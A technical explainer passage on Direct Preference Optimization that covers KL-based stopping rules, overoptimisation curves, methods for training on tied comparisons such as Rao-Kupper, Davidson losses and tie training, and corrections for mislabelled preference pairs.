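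Some developers skip even that and use the winners in the dataset, as Rafailov and colleagues did. When the reference has learned to imitate those winners, the negative of their average log-ratio, log π(w) − log ref(w), approximates the opposite KL. The substitution is unsafe when the winners come from a source other than the reference. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, point out that the responses in UltraFeedback, a common preference dataset, come from a pool of models that includes GPT-4. The substitution is also only approximate when the reference wrote both responses in each pair, because the winners are then a selection of its samples. In that case, it would be better to pool the winners and losers.

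In *SAFE-DRIFT*, Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026) use the opposite KL to limit side effects in supervised fine-tuning. They measure it on prompts outside the training task and use Pinsker's inequality to bound the harm. Averaged over those prompts, the probability of any given set of bad outputs can't have risen by more than the square root of half the KL. A KL of 0.02 caps the rise at 10 percentage points, but a KL of 2 caps it at 100, which is no protection. The bound is therefore most useful for short answers, such as yes or no, where the divergence can stay small.

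### Winners, losers and held-out pairs

Because of likelihood displacement, the margin can grow even while the winners become less likely, so developers need to log winners and losers separately. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) describes 16 DPO configurations for a 9-billion-parameter model that handles customer-service tasks, with 161 preference pairs taken from the model's own successes and failures. The deployed configuration had an average winner log-ratio of +0.03, a margin of 2.83 and an accuracy (the share of pairs with a positive margin) of 93 per cent. A more aggressive configuration had a higher margin, 5.05, and a higher accuracy, 94 per cent, but its average winner log-ratio had fallen to −1.16 and the model could no longer do much of its airline and retail work.

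The developers conclude that their most useful warning sign was whether the log-ratio for winners was positive. Their evidence comes from one model without repeated runs, and Rafailov and colleagues saw quality improve while winners became less probable. A negative value is a reason to read some of the policy's responses and find out what became more probable instead, but it is not by itself a reason to stop training.

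Margins on the training pairs mostly show how well the policy has fitted them, so developers also track margins on held-out pairs. A gap between the two is a sign of memorisation. (The next section covers held-out ties, which need separate treatment.) Held-out margins don't cover outputs that resemble neither response in a pair. The held-out loss has the same defect, and Barla and colleagues call it only a loose proxy for response quality.

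The checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss can come later or earlier than the one that performs best. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), DPO's held-out loss was lowest after one epoch (one full pass through the data), but the reward was slightly higher after half an epoch. *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the opposite for supervised fine-tuning. The held-out loss rose after step 600, yet two of the runs did best on four benchmarks at the final checkpoint, step 1396.

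### How quality rises and falls

Rafailov and colleagues (2024) provided the foundational evidence on how a model's distance from its starting point relates to its quality under DPO. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using about 92,000 preference pairs from the TL;DR dataset. They compared DPO with IPO, which penalises the squared distance between the margin and a fixed target, and SLiC, which stops increasing the margin once it reaches a threshold. For each loss and model size, they tried seven values of β and trained for one epoch, saving checkpoints along the way. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with those in the dataset.

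With all three losses, the win rate rose with KL and then fell. The runs with a loose constraint mostly peaked after only 25 per cent of the epoch, then got worse as KL kept growing. The smallest model moved furthest and overoptimised almost at once, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Penalising length changed the curve but didn't remove the fall. The same pattern appeared with Gemma2-2b on a different, helpfulness and harmlessness dataset.

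For DPO and SLiC, accuracy on preference pairs had little or no correlation with the win rate. For IPO, the correlation was weak and appeared only because larger models did better on both measures. It vanished among models of the same size. Training loss predicted the win rate no better. A developer who had picked checkpoints by either measure would have had no reliable way to avoid the decline in win rate.

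To describe the rise and fall, Rafailov and colleagues borrowed a curve from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*:

R(d) = d × (a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL from policy to reference

Gao and colleagues studied reinforcement learning against a separate reward model. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges to label comparisons, then trained smaller reward models on those labels. As they optimised a policy against a small model, the large model's score, R, rose and then fell. The constants a and b in the curve for R depend on the setup and have to be fitted.

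The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). If a is twice b, for example, quality peaks at a KL of about 7.4. For any a and b, the curve returns to zero when KL reaches about 7.4 times its value at the peak, so in this example the gain is gone at a KL of about 55.

With win rates in place of R, the curve fitted the DPO-style runs with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d did about equally well, so the data are better evidence that the win rate rises and then falls than that it follows this particular formula. With 256 posts, a win rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 3 points, which makes a peak hard to locate. The curve is useful for summarising checkpoints on both sides of a peak, but it is risky to use it to predict a peak that no checkpoint has reached.

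### How much movement the data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons gave better results and less overoptimisation, but they couldn't find a simple rule for how much. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but training for four epochs on the same comparisons didn't.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose the missing rule. In their model, the true rewards of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and only a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any one prompt. If a developer has M comparisons and allows a KL of at most K, the average gain in true reward obeys

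gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The minimum comes from two separate limits, one set by the KL budget and the other by the data. Under the KL budget, a policy that starts without knowledge of the rewards can gain at most σ√(2K) by moving a KL divergence of K from its starting point. The data limit the gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt, and responses that nobody compared are, as far as anyone knows, no better than average. A policy can therefore do no more than pick the best of the relevant compared responses, and the best of n normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log n).

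The KL budget should therefore grow like log(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, and a larger one lets the policy fit errors in the estimated rewards. If p is 0.01, the logarithm is 7.6 with 100,000 comparisons and 9.9 with a million, so ten times as much data justifies only 2.3 more units of KL and raises the ceiling on the gain by 14 per cent.

The same form holds when labels are random draws from the Bradley-Terry model, though the guaranteed gain then depends on how noisy the labels are. The guarantee also contains log(p√(2M)) instead of log(1 + 2pM), and this term grows by only about 1.2 for each tenfold increase in data. Nobody knows p for a real dataset either. The theory gives a rate for raising a budget but no starting value.

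To test the rate, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to label up to 300,000 pairs, and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on the labels. They then used the small models to choose among as many as 8,192 responses per prompt. The best true reward grew in line with √(log M), which explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation when labels were clean and about 95 to 96 per cent when a third of them differed from the clean ones. The exact form is still uncertain, because log M fitted nearly as well (99.0 against 99.2 per cent for the smallest model with clean labels). But growth is clearly slow, since curves proportional to M or √M fitted far worse.

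These experiments selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model without training a policy. This limits their use to developers, because the same KL can correspond to different amounts of optimisation in different methods. Gao and colleagues showed this by comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Best-of-n has a KL of log n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 when n is 1,000. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to reach peak performance and to decline from it. The researchers explain that some changes to a policy add KL without affecting the reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal. Developers therefore cannot use a safe KL for best-of-n to set a limit for DPO, and a limit found for DPO may not suit a variant with a different loss.

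KL is a more dependable guide within one method than across methods. In the reinforcement learning runs of Gao and colleagues, true reward depended only on the KL reached, whatever the size of the KL penalty, so the penalty acted like stopping early. They warn that this may depend on their training settings. If the result holds for a given setup, saving several checkpoints from one run can replace training again with several values of β, and it takes less compute.

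### A stopping rule

Measurements on preference pairs cannot replace judging what the policy writes. A workable rule is to have a judge choose among the checkpoints whose KL from the reference is below a set limit. The limit is needed because the judge has its own biases, which a policy far from the reference may exploit.

1. Before training, set aside preference pairs, a set of validation prompts and a separate set of test prompts. Choose a judge other than the one that labelled the training pairs.
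2. Set a KL ceiling from a pilot run with the same method and model.
3. Save checkpoints at short intervals in the first quarter of the epoch, and less often after that.
4. At each checkpoint, sample responses to the validation prompts, estimate KL, and have the judge compare the responses with the reference's, in random order. Log the winners and losers of the held-out pairs separately.
5. Stop when KL passes the ceiling, or when two checkpoints in a row score more than one standard error below the best so far.
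6. Among the checkpoints under the ceiling, take the earliest one within a standard error of the best score. Then run the test prompts once.

The last step matters because the highest of several noisy scores is partly due to luck. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) also selects a checkpoint on limited validation data before evaluating it on independent test items.

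In a hypothetical run, a developer trains a model on 60,000 pairs with β at 0.1 and has 1,000 validation prompts. A pilot on 6,000 pairs had peaked at a KL of about 8. The theory would allow the KL to be 1.2 to 2.3 higher with ten times the data. Nobody has tested the theory on DPO, but the developer uses it to set a provisional ceiling of 10.

| Share of epoch | KL | Winners' log-ratio | Losers' log-ratio | Held-out accuracy | Win rate against reference |
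|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.1 | +0.4 | −1.8 | 61% | 54.0% |
| 10% | 2.9 | −0.5 | −6.1 | 66% | 58.6% |
| 15% | 5.2 | −2.4 | −12.0 | 69% | 61.9% |
| 25% | 8.7 | −6.8 | −22.0 | 71% | 62.8% |
| 50% | 15.8 | −19.0 | −44.0 | 73% | 60.1% |

Training stops at 50 per cent of the epoch, where KL has passed the ceiling. Held-out accuracy is highest there, and the average margin has grown from 0.22 to 2.5, so a developer who looked only at results on the preference pairs would have kept training. Of the four checkpoints under the ceiling, the one at 25 per cent has the best win rate, 62.8 per cent, with a standard error of 1.5 points. The checkpoint at 15 per cent has a win rate within one standard error of the best and has moved much less, so the rule selects it.

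The checkpoint's winners have a log-ratio of −2.4, so a typical winner has about a tenth of its original probability. The developer therefore reads a sample of responses before accepting the checkpoint, and finds that the lost probability has moved to rewordings of good answers. The win rate on the test prompts is 60.7 per cent, a little below the validation score.

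## Deciding what to do with tied comparisons

A developer who can tell which preference pairs are ties has five options: discard them, keep them with a forced winner, include each pair twice with each response preferred once, train with a loss that allows ties, or use them for supervised fine-tuning instead. The choice also matters for prompts outside the dataset, because every policy divides probability between equally good responses, even if it never trained on a tie.

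### Discarding ties

Developers of large models have often discarded ties. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples from that year. The Llama 3 team ran DPO only on pairs whose winner was labelled "better" or "significantly better", and dropped pairs with similar responses. The Qwen2 team sampled several responses from the current policy and used a reward model to pick the best and the worst, which leaves few close pairs. In 2025, the Olmo 3 team paired responses from a strong model with responses from a much weaker one, which has a similar effect.

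Discarding ties removes labels that reflect no real preference, but it wastes judgements that cost money to collect. It also leaves the policy to generalise from the clear pairs alone. If the winners in those pairs tend to be longer, the policy will learn to prefer the longer of two equally good responses, and nothing in the data will counteract this.

### Two losses with room for a tie

Statisticians had extended Bradley-Terry to ties by 1970. Rao and Kupper (1967) supposed that a judge cannot perceive a difference in quality below some threshold t, and reports a tie instead. If m is the margin of A over B, the three outcomes have these probabilities:

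P(A wins) = sigmoid(m − t)

P(B wins) = sigmoid(−m − t)

P(tie) = (exp(2t) − 1) × sigmoid(m − t) × sigmoid(−m − t)

Davidson (1970) wanted the ratio between the two chances of winning to stay at exp(m), as in Bradley-Terry, which the Rao-Kupper model does not allow. His model makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning, with a parameter ν that sets how common ties are:

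P(A wins) = exp(m/2) / D

P(B wins) = exp(−m/2) / D

P(tie) = 2ν / D, where D = exp(m/2) + exp(−m/2) + 2ν

Chen and colleagues replaced the Bradley-Terry model in DPO with Rao-Kupper and with Davidson. The loss on a pair is then the negative log probability of the recorded outcome, whether a win or a tie. They assumed that two equally good responses tie half the time, which gives t = log 3 (about 1.10) for Rao-Kupper and ν = 1 for Davidson, and did not tune either value. As the margin grows from 0 to 2, the chance of a tie falls from 50 per cent to 25 per cent under Rao-Kupper and to 39 per cent under Davidson.

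On a tied pair, both losses are lowest at a margin of zero. A gradient step moves the parameters in the direction

β × pull × [gradient of log π(A) − gradient of log π(B)]

For Rao-Kupper, the pull is sigmoid(t − m) − sigmoid(t + m). For Davidson with ν = 1, it is −½ tanh(m/4), where tanh rises from −1 to 1 and equals zero at zero. Both pulls are negative when A is ahead and positive when B is ahead, so the step narrows the lead in either case. The table compares these pulls with those of plain DPO at several values of A's lead.

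| Treatment of the tie | m = 0 | m = 0.5 | m = 2 | m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced label, A wins | +0.50 | +0.38 | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Forced label, B wins | −0.50 | −0.62 | −0.88 | −0.99 |
| Both labels, half weight each | 0 | −0.12 | −0.38 | −0.49 |
| Davidson | 0 | −0.06 | −0.23 | −0.42 |
| Rao-Kupper | 0 | −0.19 | −0.67 | −0.98 |

The Davidson loss with ν = 1 is closely related to labelling ties both ways. P(A wins) is then sigmoid(m/2) squared, and P(tie) is 2 × sigmoid(m/2) × sigmoid(−m/2). Taking logs shows that, apart from a constant, the loss is twice the plain DPO loss with β halved and each tie entered twice, once with each label, at half weight. The factor of two makes little difference with an optimiser that rescales its gradients, such as RMSProp, which Chen and colleagues used. Their results for the Davidson loss are therefore also evidence about labelling ties both ways.

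The Rao-Kupper loss also affects clear pairs. A winner has to beat its opponent by more than the threshold, so a clear pair starts with a weight of 0.75 instead of 0.5.

### Results in translation and summarisation

For translation from Chinese to English, Chen and colleagues sampled 32 translations of each sentence from a 7-billion-parameter model and scored them with BLEURT, a learned metric that compares a translation with a human one. They paired the best translation with the worst to make a clear pair. To make a tie, they paired the two distinct translations with the closest scores and treated the slightly higher-scoring one as the nominal winner. Half of the combined training pairs were ties. They did the same for French to English, with only about 800 pairs of each kind.

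The summarisation experiment used a 2.8-billion-parameter model and the TL;DR dataset, which doesn't mark ties. Ties were identified by training a model with DPO on the whole dataset and taking the pair with the smallest margin for each prompt, which gave about 15 per cent of the data. A reward model then compared each new policy's summaries with human ones. The table gives each method's best result across the values of β tested, along with the KL divergence for that result.

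| Training | Chinese–English, BLEURT | KL | Summaries, win rate | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 67.1 | 29 | 71.5% | 57 |
| DPO, ties with forced winners | 66.6 | 18 | 69.5% | 71 |
| Rao-Kupper, with ties | 67.1 | 12 | 68.0% | 12 |
| Davidson, with ties | 67.1 | 13 | 71.5% | 54 |

The translation column leaves out one DPO run that scored 67.7 with a KL of 174. The model in that run had learned to write translations three times as long as the human ones, and BLEURT did not penalise the extra length.

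Adding forced ties without changing β usually lowered the KL. In summarisation at a β of 0.1, the KL fell from 27 to 17 and the win rate from 62.5 to 57.4 per cent. In French to English translation at a β of 0.5, however, the KL rose from 16.7 to 22.

The tie-aware losses kept more of the quality at low KL. At a KL of about 10, the Davidson policy won 67.2 per cent of its summary comparisons and the policy trained on clear pairs won 63.7 per cent. With 256 test posts and one random seed, this gap could be chance, so the similar pattern across several values of β is better evidence than any single pair of runs. The advantage in translation is also less certain than it looks in the table, because the search for plain DPO stopped at a β of about 1.5. Quality was still at its best there and the KL was still falling, so a larger β might have closed some of the gap.

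Another test reversed the label on every tie to check whether the forced labels held any information. At a β of 0.3, plain DPO won 58.6 per cent of the summary comparisons with the original tie labels and 60.9 per cent with the reversed ones. The Rao-Kupper and Davidson losses won 68.0 and 68.8 per cent with the same pairs. The tie labels evidently held almost no information, and forcing the policy to learn them lowered its win rate by 7 to 10 percentage points.

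Neither loss protects against a flawed metric. In French-to-English translation, one Davidson run produced translations more than four times as long as the human ones, with almost no drop in BLEURT. The ties in these experiments came from a metric and a model, because in 2024 no substantial preference dataset had ties marked by people. Annotation guidelines typically required annotators to pick a winner.

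### Why ties can both cause drift and restrain it

Forcing a label on a tie pushes its margin away from zero, and even an accidental 6 to 4 split in the labels can change the odds between two equal responses by a factor of 58. Yet adding ties with forced labels usually kept the policy closer to the reference. Chen and colleagues explain that the ideal DPO policy keeps the reference's odds between two responses when each wins half the time, so every tie limits how far the policy moves.

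This explanation is about averages, while drift comes from individual labels. Suppose there are 100 ties, each between a long response and a short one, and a coin toss picks each winner. The policy has learned from other data to favour length, and gives the long response a margin of 2 in every pair. The 50 labels that favour the long response each push the margin up with a weight of 0.12, and the other 50 each push it down with a weight of 0.88. The net push is 38 towards zero, and it disappears only when the policy has no preference about length.

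Ties with forced labels therefore limit a policy's drift when many ties share a feature and the labels don't favour it. They cause drift when there are few ties, when the annotators share a bias, or when the network memorises each label separately. In the translation runs, the margins on the training ties stayed near zero throughout the single epoch of training, which is consistent with the labels averaging out.

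Forcing a preference on tied pairs adds noise even when the labels are balanced. At a margin of zero, each forced label still contributes a gradient with a weight of 0.5 in an arbitrary direction, and these gradients cancel only roughly. The tie-aware losses have zero gradient for ties at that margin. This may be why they preserved quality where forced labels did not, although the extra weight that Rao-Kupper gives to clear pairs could also have contributed.

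The difference should matter most for pairs of similar responses, such as the pairs of refusals in Razin and colleagues' experiments, where each pair kept one label throughout training. If a developer puts both labels in the same loss, the gradient on such a pair is zero at the start of training. This needs no extra forward passes, since both labels use the same four log-probabilities. But like plain DPO, none of these losses constrain the pair's total probability.

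Discarding ties avoids the noise they add but also removes their restraint on drift. The table shows the average and standard deviation of the margins that Chen and colleagues' translation models gave to 3,980 tied pairs from a held-out test set.

| Training | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 | β = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 0.7 ± 13.2 | 0.6 ± 9.4 | 0.4 ± 7.9 |
| DPO, ties with forced winners | 0.4 ± 4.8 | 0.3 ± 3.2 | 0.2 ± 2.7 |
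| Rao-Kupper, with ties | 0.0 ± 1.3 | 0.0 ± 1.4 | 0.0 ± 1.7 |
| Davidson, with ties | 0.0 ± 2.0 | 0.1 ± 2.3 | 0.0 ± 2.4 |

The policy trained only on clear pairs strongly preferred some translations over others of equal quality. The spread of 13.2 comes from the run that produced overlong translations, so it is an extreme case, but the spread is still 7.9 at a β of 1.0, where the translations were of normal length.

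This kind of measurement is useful in any run, but ties need different statistics from clear pairs. Accuracy is meaningless on a tie, and the average margin means little because the order of the two responses is arbitrary and large margins in opposite directions cancel. A better statistic is the root mean square of the margins on held-out ties, divided by β when comparing runs with different values of β. The Rao-Kupper spread is almost the same at a β of 0.1 as at 1.0, but a margin of 1.3 at the first setting means that the odds between two equal translations changed by a factor of about 440,000, while a margin of 1.7 at the second means a factor of 5.5.

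### Tie training

If ties limit the effect of whatever a policy has wrongly learned from clear pairs, deliberately adding more of them may help. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) propose this in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, calling it tie training. They divide the features of a response into causal ones, which determine how good it is, and spurious ones, which only correlate with quality in the training data. They assume that changing a spurious feature alone would not change anyone's preference.

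Their theory concerns a log-linear policy, in which the log-probability of a response is a weighted sum of its features, apart from a constant for each prompt. Let θ be the change in the weights since the reference. As long as margins stay well below 1, DPO with unlimited data settles where

Σθ = (2/β) μ

Here μ is the average difference in features between winner and loser, and Σ is a matrix that holds the average products of those differences. Consider an example with one causal feature, accuracy, and one spurious feature, length, with β at 1. Suppose winners exceed losers by 0.3 in accuracy and 0.2 in length on average, and Σ has 1 on its diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere, so accuracy and length tend to go together. Solving the equation gives accuracy a weight of 0.53 and length a weight of 0.13. More data of the same kind would leave μ and Σ unchanged, so the policy would still favour length.

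Moya and colleagues prove that spurious weights are generically nonzero, meaning that they vanish only if the terms happen to cancel. But the terms can cancel for a systematic reason. In the example, they cancel when winners are longer by 0.15, which is the difference that the link between length and accuracy would produce by itself. Winners are longer by exactly this amount if annotators follow Bradley-Terry and the policy's causal features capture everything the annotators respond to. Length gets a weight when it helps predict the labels beyond what those features can, for instance because the model represents accuracy only roughly. Real models probably do represent accuracy roughly, so the problem is realistic, but the DPO loss doesn't make it inevitable.

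For tie training, a developer collects pairs that are equal in the causal features but differ in the spurious ones, gives each a random winner, and mixes them with the ordinary pairs. The loss function stays the same. The random labels add nothing to μ, and the ties add only to the spurious-feature part of Σ. If 30 per cent of the pairs in the example are ties, and their mean squared length difference is the same as that of ordinary pairs, the weight on length falls from 0.13 to 0.08. If it is five times as large, the weight falls to 0.03. The weight on accuracy rises slightly, to 0.56 in the first case and 0.58 in the second. A few ties with large differences in a spurious feature can therefore reduce its weight more than many ties with small differences.

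The result depends on small margins, a log-linear policy and a further regularity condition, so Moya and colleagues also tested the method on a small neural network, where the theory doesn't strictly apply. They reversed the spurious correlation after training. The network trained without ties then chose the better option only about 25 per cent of the time, and adding more ordinary data didn't help. When ties made up a quarter of the training data, the network chose the better option about 70 per cent of the time.

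They then trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to recommend hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while details such as building age and lobby size merely correlated with quality. The run with ties used 30 per cent of them. (The paper writes this as α = 0.3, although α in its theory is the share of ordinary pairs.)

| Training | Correlation kept | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
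|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

Extra data alone doesn't explain the improvement, because the same number of ties with little contrast in the spurious details brought accuracy under reversal to only 77 per cent. The table also shows that the tie-trained model did better when the correlation between the spurious details and quality was reversed than when it was absent. This is odd, because a model that ignored the details should do equally well in both cases. The tie-trained model may have come to rely on them slightly in the opposite direction.

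### Finding pairs that are really tied

In the hotel experiment, a formula determined the quality of every option, so finding ties was easy. With natural responses, someone has to judge whether two are equally good. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover how to do this at scale, and suggest three approaches. If developers know which attribute is spurious, they can edit it directly. If they only suspect certain attributes, such as verbosity or formatting, a model can rewrite a response to vary each one while preserving its content. If they have no candidates, pairing responses written for other prompts can produce something like a tie, since neither answers the question.

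The third approach fits the theory least well, because two irrelevant responses may still differ in causal features. However, Moya and colleagues argue that ties need not be exact as long as the pairs differ much more in spurious features than in quality, and they used near-ties in the neural network and hotel experiments.

A biased judge is a more serious problem. Suppose a judge is biased toward long answers and calls a tie between a long answer and a slightly better short one. Balanced labels on this pair teach the policy that the extra length makes up for the lower quality. Tie training can't make the policy less biased than the judge who certifies the ties. It can still help if the developer uses a slower, more careful judge for the ties than for most of the data, because the policy then loses the biases that only the faster judge had.

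Random labels are safer for near-ties than the judge's picks, even when the judge is careful enough to identify near-ties reliably. Random labels have no systematic bias, while a judge's bias has the most influence when its preference is slight. If the judge even slightly prefers longer responses, the winners of close pairs will mostly be the longer ones, and training on them will make the length bias worse.

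Another alternative is to construct pairs in which the better response has less of the spurious feature. Each such pair pushes harder against the feature than a tie does, but the developer has to know which feature to target, and too many of these pairs would make the policy averse to that feature. The loss on a balanced tie is lowest at a margin of zero, so the tie stops pushing against the feature once the margin reaches zero. Ties can also correct for features that nobody has thought of, if some of the tied pairs differ in them.

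### Choosing which ties to train on

Ties are not all equally useful. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, start from the loss for a tie with both labels at half weight:

tie loss = −½ [log sigmoid(m) + log sigmoid(−m)]

In a log-linear policy, the margin on a true tie comes only from spurious features. Let d be the difference between the two responses in those features. The margin is then β times the dot product of d with the spurious weights, and the gradient of the loss with respect to those weights is

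(β/2) tanh(m/2) d

Training on a tie shrinks the margin between the two responses. The gradient is at 5 per cent of its maximum strength when the margin is 0.1 and at 76 per cent when it is 2. If the policy already favours neither response, the tie has no effect.

How much a tie reduces the policy's overall reliance on spurious features also depends on the tie's direction, and some ties increase that reliance. Moya and colleagues derive a score for this reduction, called the tie's influence. Choosing the ties with the highest influence is best for small changes, but the score requires the curvature of the training loss, which takes a lot of computation to estimate for a language model. They also propose a rule that takes less computation, which is to choose the ties with the largest margins, positive or negative. Among rules that use only margins, it is the best on average if the differences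 d follow a normal distribution shaped like that of the ordinary pairs.

The developer first trains a policy on the ordinary pairs, then computes its margins on a pool of candidate ties. The developer then picks a winner at random for each selected tie and restarts training from the original model with both kinds of pair. Moya and colleagues tested this with the same Llama model on two tasks. One was a new version of the hotel task. In the other, the better response was the safe one, and it usually contained more copies of a blue diamond emoji. The table gives accuracy with the spurious correlation reversed, averaged over three seeds.

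| Ties added to 5,000 ordinary pairs | Hotels | Emojis |
|---|---|---|
| 500 at random | 74.6% | 59.3% |
| 500 with the largest margins | 92.1% | 68.4% |
| All 2,000 | 95.3% | 75.5% |

Without ties, accuracy on the hotel task was 30.5 per cent. The margin rule did about as well as the influence score on hotels and better on emojis, so the influence score's extra computation brought no benefit on either task. In a single run with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, selection also did better than 500 random ties on the hotel task, at 62.6 per cent against 27.2.

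A model could score well under reversal by learning the opposite shortcut, so Moya and colleagues also tested with the correlation removed. Models trained with selected ties were still more accurate than those trained with random ties, at 92.9 versus 85.7 per cent on hotels and 81.3 versus 77.5 per cent on emojis. For hotels, the average squared margin on held-out ties fell from 27.4 when training without ties to 1.4 with 500 selected ties.

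On the emoji task, the correction with all 2,000 ties lowered accuracy on data like the training set from 96.1 to 92.6 per cent. Some of this drop is expected, because the policy stopped using a cue that really did predict the winner. A developer who looks only at held-out accuracy from the same distribution would wrongly count the correction as a failure.

Adding ties to a policy that had already finished its preference training worked less well. With all 2,000 ties, continuing from that policy gave 80.2 per cent on the reversed hotel test, against 95.3 per cent for starting again, and the average squared margin on held-out hotel ties rose to 32.8. Continuing was better with only 100 ties, but the margins suggest it didn't remove the policy's reliance on the spurious details.

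The ties in these experiments all came from editing known attributes, so a large margin always meant that the policy was wrong. When people or models have judged the ties, a large margin could also mean that the policy has detected a real difference the judge missed. Ranking by margin would then put the worst labeling mistakes at the top. A developer should have someone check a sample of the selected pairs before training on them.

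### Supervised training on close pairs

The remaining option removes close pairs from preference training but keeps their responses. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* proposes this method and calls it MixDPO, but a different 2026 paper is also titled MixDPO. "Margin" here means the gap between the two responses' quality ratings, not the difference in their implicit rewards.

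The paper's own first experiment supports filtering. It divides UltraFeedback into three groups by rating gap and trains Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. Quality fell as the gap shrank, and the models trained on smaller gaps also had lower accuracy on the preference pairs and learned more slowly. About half the pairs in the dataset have a gap below 1 point, so filtering can remove a lot of data. Several methods from 2025 filter out difficult pairs, including SelectiveDPO, which ranks pairs by validation loss.

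MixDPO sorts the pairs from the largest gap between winner and loser to the smallest and trains on them with DPO in that order. When the gap falls below 0.5, as it does for 7,387 of the about 61,000 pairs in UltraFeedback, MixDPO switches to supervised fine-tuning on the winners. Supervised fine-tuning has no term that lowers the loser's probability, which removes that cause of likelihood displacement.

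On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, Llama-3-8B reached a length-adjusted win rate of 14.4 per cent with MixDPO, 9.4 per cent with plain DPO and 8.9 per cent with SelectiveDPO. Keeping MixDPO's sorted DPO stage but dropping the close pairs, instead of using them for supervised training, lowered this win rate. The close pairs therefore seem to have contributed something beyond the effect of sorting.

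The results are less consistent than the paper's summary suggests. On Arena-Hard, another benchmark judged by a model, MixDPO scored 16.6 per cent with Llama-3-8B, while plain DPO scored 20.4 per cent. The results also depend heavily on the threshold. Raising it to 1 reduced the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 to 6.5 per cent. Raising it to 1.5, which sends about half of the data to supervised training, reduced the win rate to 3.8 per cent, almost the level before any preference training. The evidence favours replacing DPO with supervised training on only the closest tenth or so of the pairs, rather than on every pair that is somewhat difficult.

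Supervised training also brings back part of the original problem. If two responses are equally good, training on the nominal winner makes it more likely than the other for no good reason. A developer can avoid this by training on both. Both responses also need to be good in absolute terms, because supervised training on a tie between two bad answers would teach the policy to produce them. A loss that only pulls the margin to zero can use such a pair safely.

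## Finding and correcting mislabelled comparisons

Annotators often disagree about which of two responses is better. *PLC-DPO* found that annotators were unanimous on 42 per cent of 10,461 pairs in MultiPref, a dataset that keeps several people's verdicts on each pair. They were split on 46 per cent, and on the other 12 per cent their most common verdict was a tie. Labels from models are also uncertain. On 8,000 held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, a separate reward model's ranking differed from the recorded label 23 per cent of the time.

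A label that other annotators or a reward model disagree with may still be correct, because people may want different things and the reward model may be wrong. Nobody knows the flip rate of a real dataset, so researchers who study label noise usually flip some labels themselves. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, did this with about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs and a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They used a reward model to compare each trained policy with a DPO policy trained on the unflipped labels, so a win rate of 50 per cent would mean no loss of quality. DPO's win rate was 45.9 per cent with 10 per cent of the labels flipped, 41.7 per cent with 20 per cent flipped and 34.5 per cent with 30 per cent flipped.

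### Correcting for a known flip rate

Random flips shrink the best margin without changing its sign. Two simple corrections assume a flip rate e and apply it to every pair. Let L(w, l) be the DPO loss with the recorded label, −log sigmoid(m), and L(l, w) the loss with the label reversed, −log sigmoid(−m). Conservative DPO, or cDPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, blends the two:

cDPO loss = (1 − e) × L(w, l) + e × L(l, w)

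This is a form of label smoothing. The slope of the loss with respect to the margin m is sigmoid(m) − (1 − e), which is zero at a margin of log((1 − e)/e), or 1.39 when e is 0.2. Above that point, the loss pushes the margin back down. The limit is loose, since at a β of 0.1 a margin of 1.39 multiplies the odds between the two responses by about a million. But the limit applies even to a pair with a single label, for which DPO has none.

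The drawback is that cDPO shrinks margins that the flips have already shrunk. In the earlier example, flipping 20 per cent of the labels reduced the best margin from 2.20 to 1.05, and cDPO would reduce it further, to 0.59.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, undo the shrinkage by subtracting the reversed loss instead of adding it:

rDPO loss = [(1 − e) × L(w, l) − e × L(l, w)] / (1 − 2e)

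The average rDPO loss on noisy labels equals the DPO loss on clean ones. Suppose the clean label is w over l, and the annotator records it correctly with probability 1 − e and reverses it with probability e. Averaged over both cases, the coefficient of L(w, l) is [(1 − e)² − e²] / (1 − 2e), which equals 1, and the two terms in L(l, w) cancel.

On a single pair, however, rDPO keeps increasing the margin m, however large it gets. The slope of its loss is −sigmoid(−m) − e/(1 − 2e). At e = 0.2, this is −0.83 at a margin of zero and approaches −0.33 as the margin grows, while DPO's slope approaches zero. The margin would therefore eventually grow in proportion to the number of training steps under rDPO, rather than with the logarithm of that number as under DPO.

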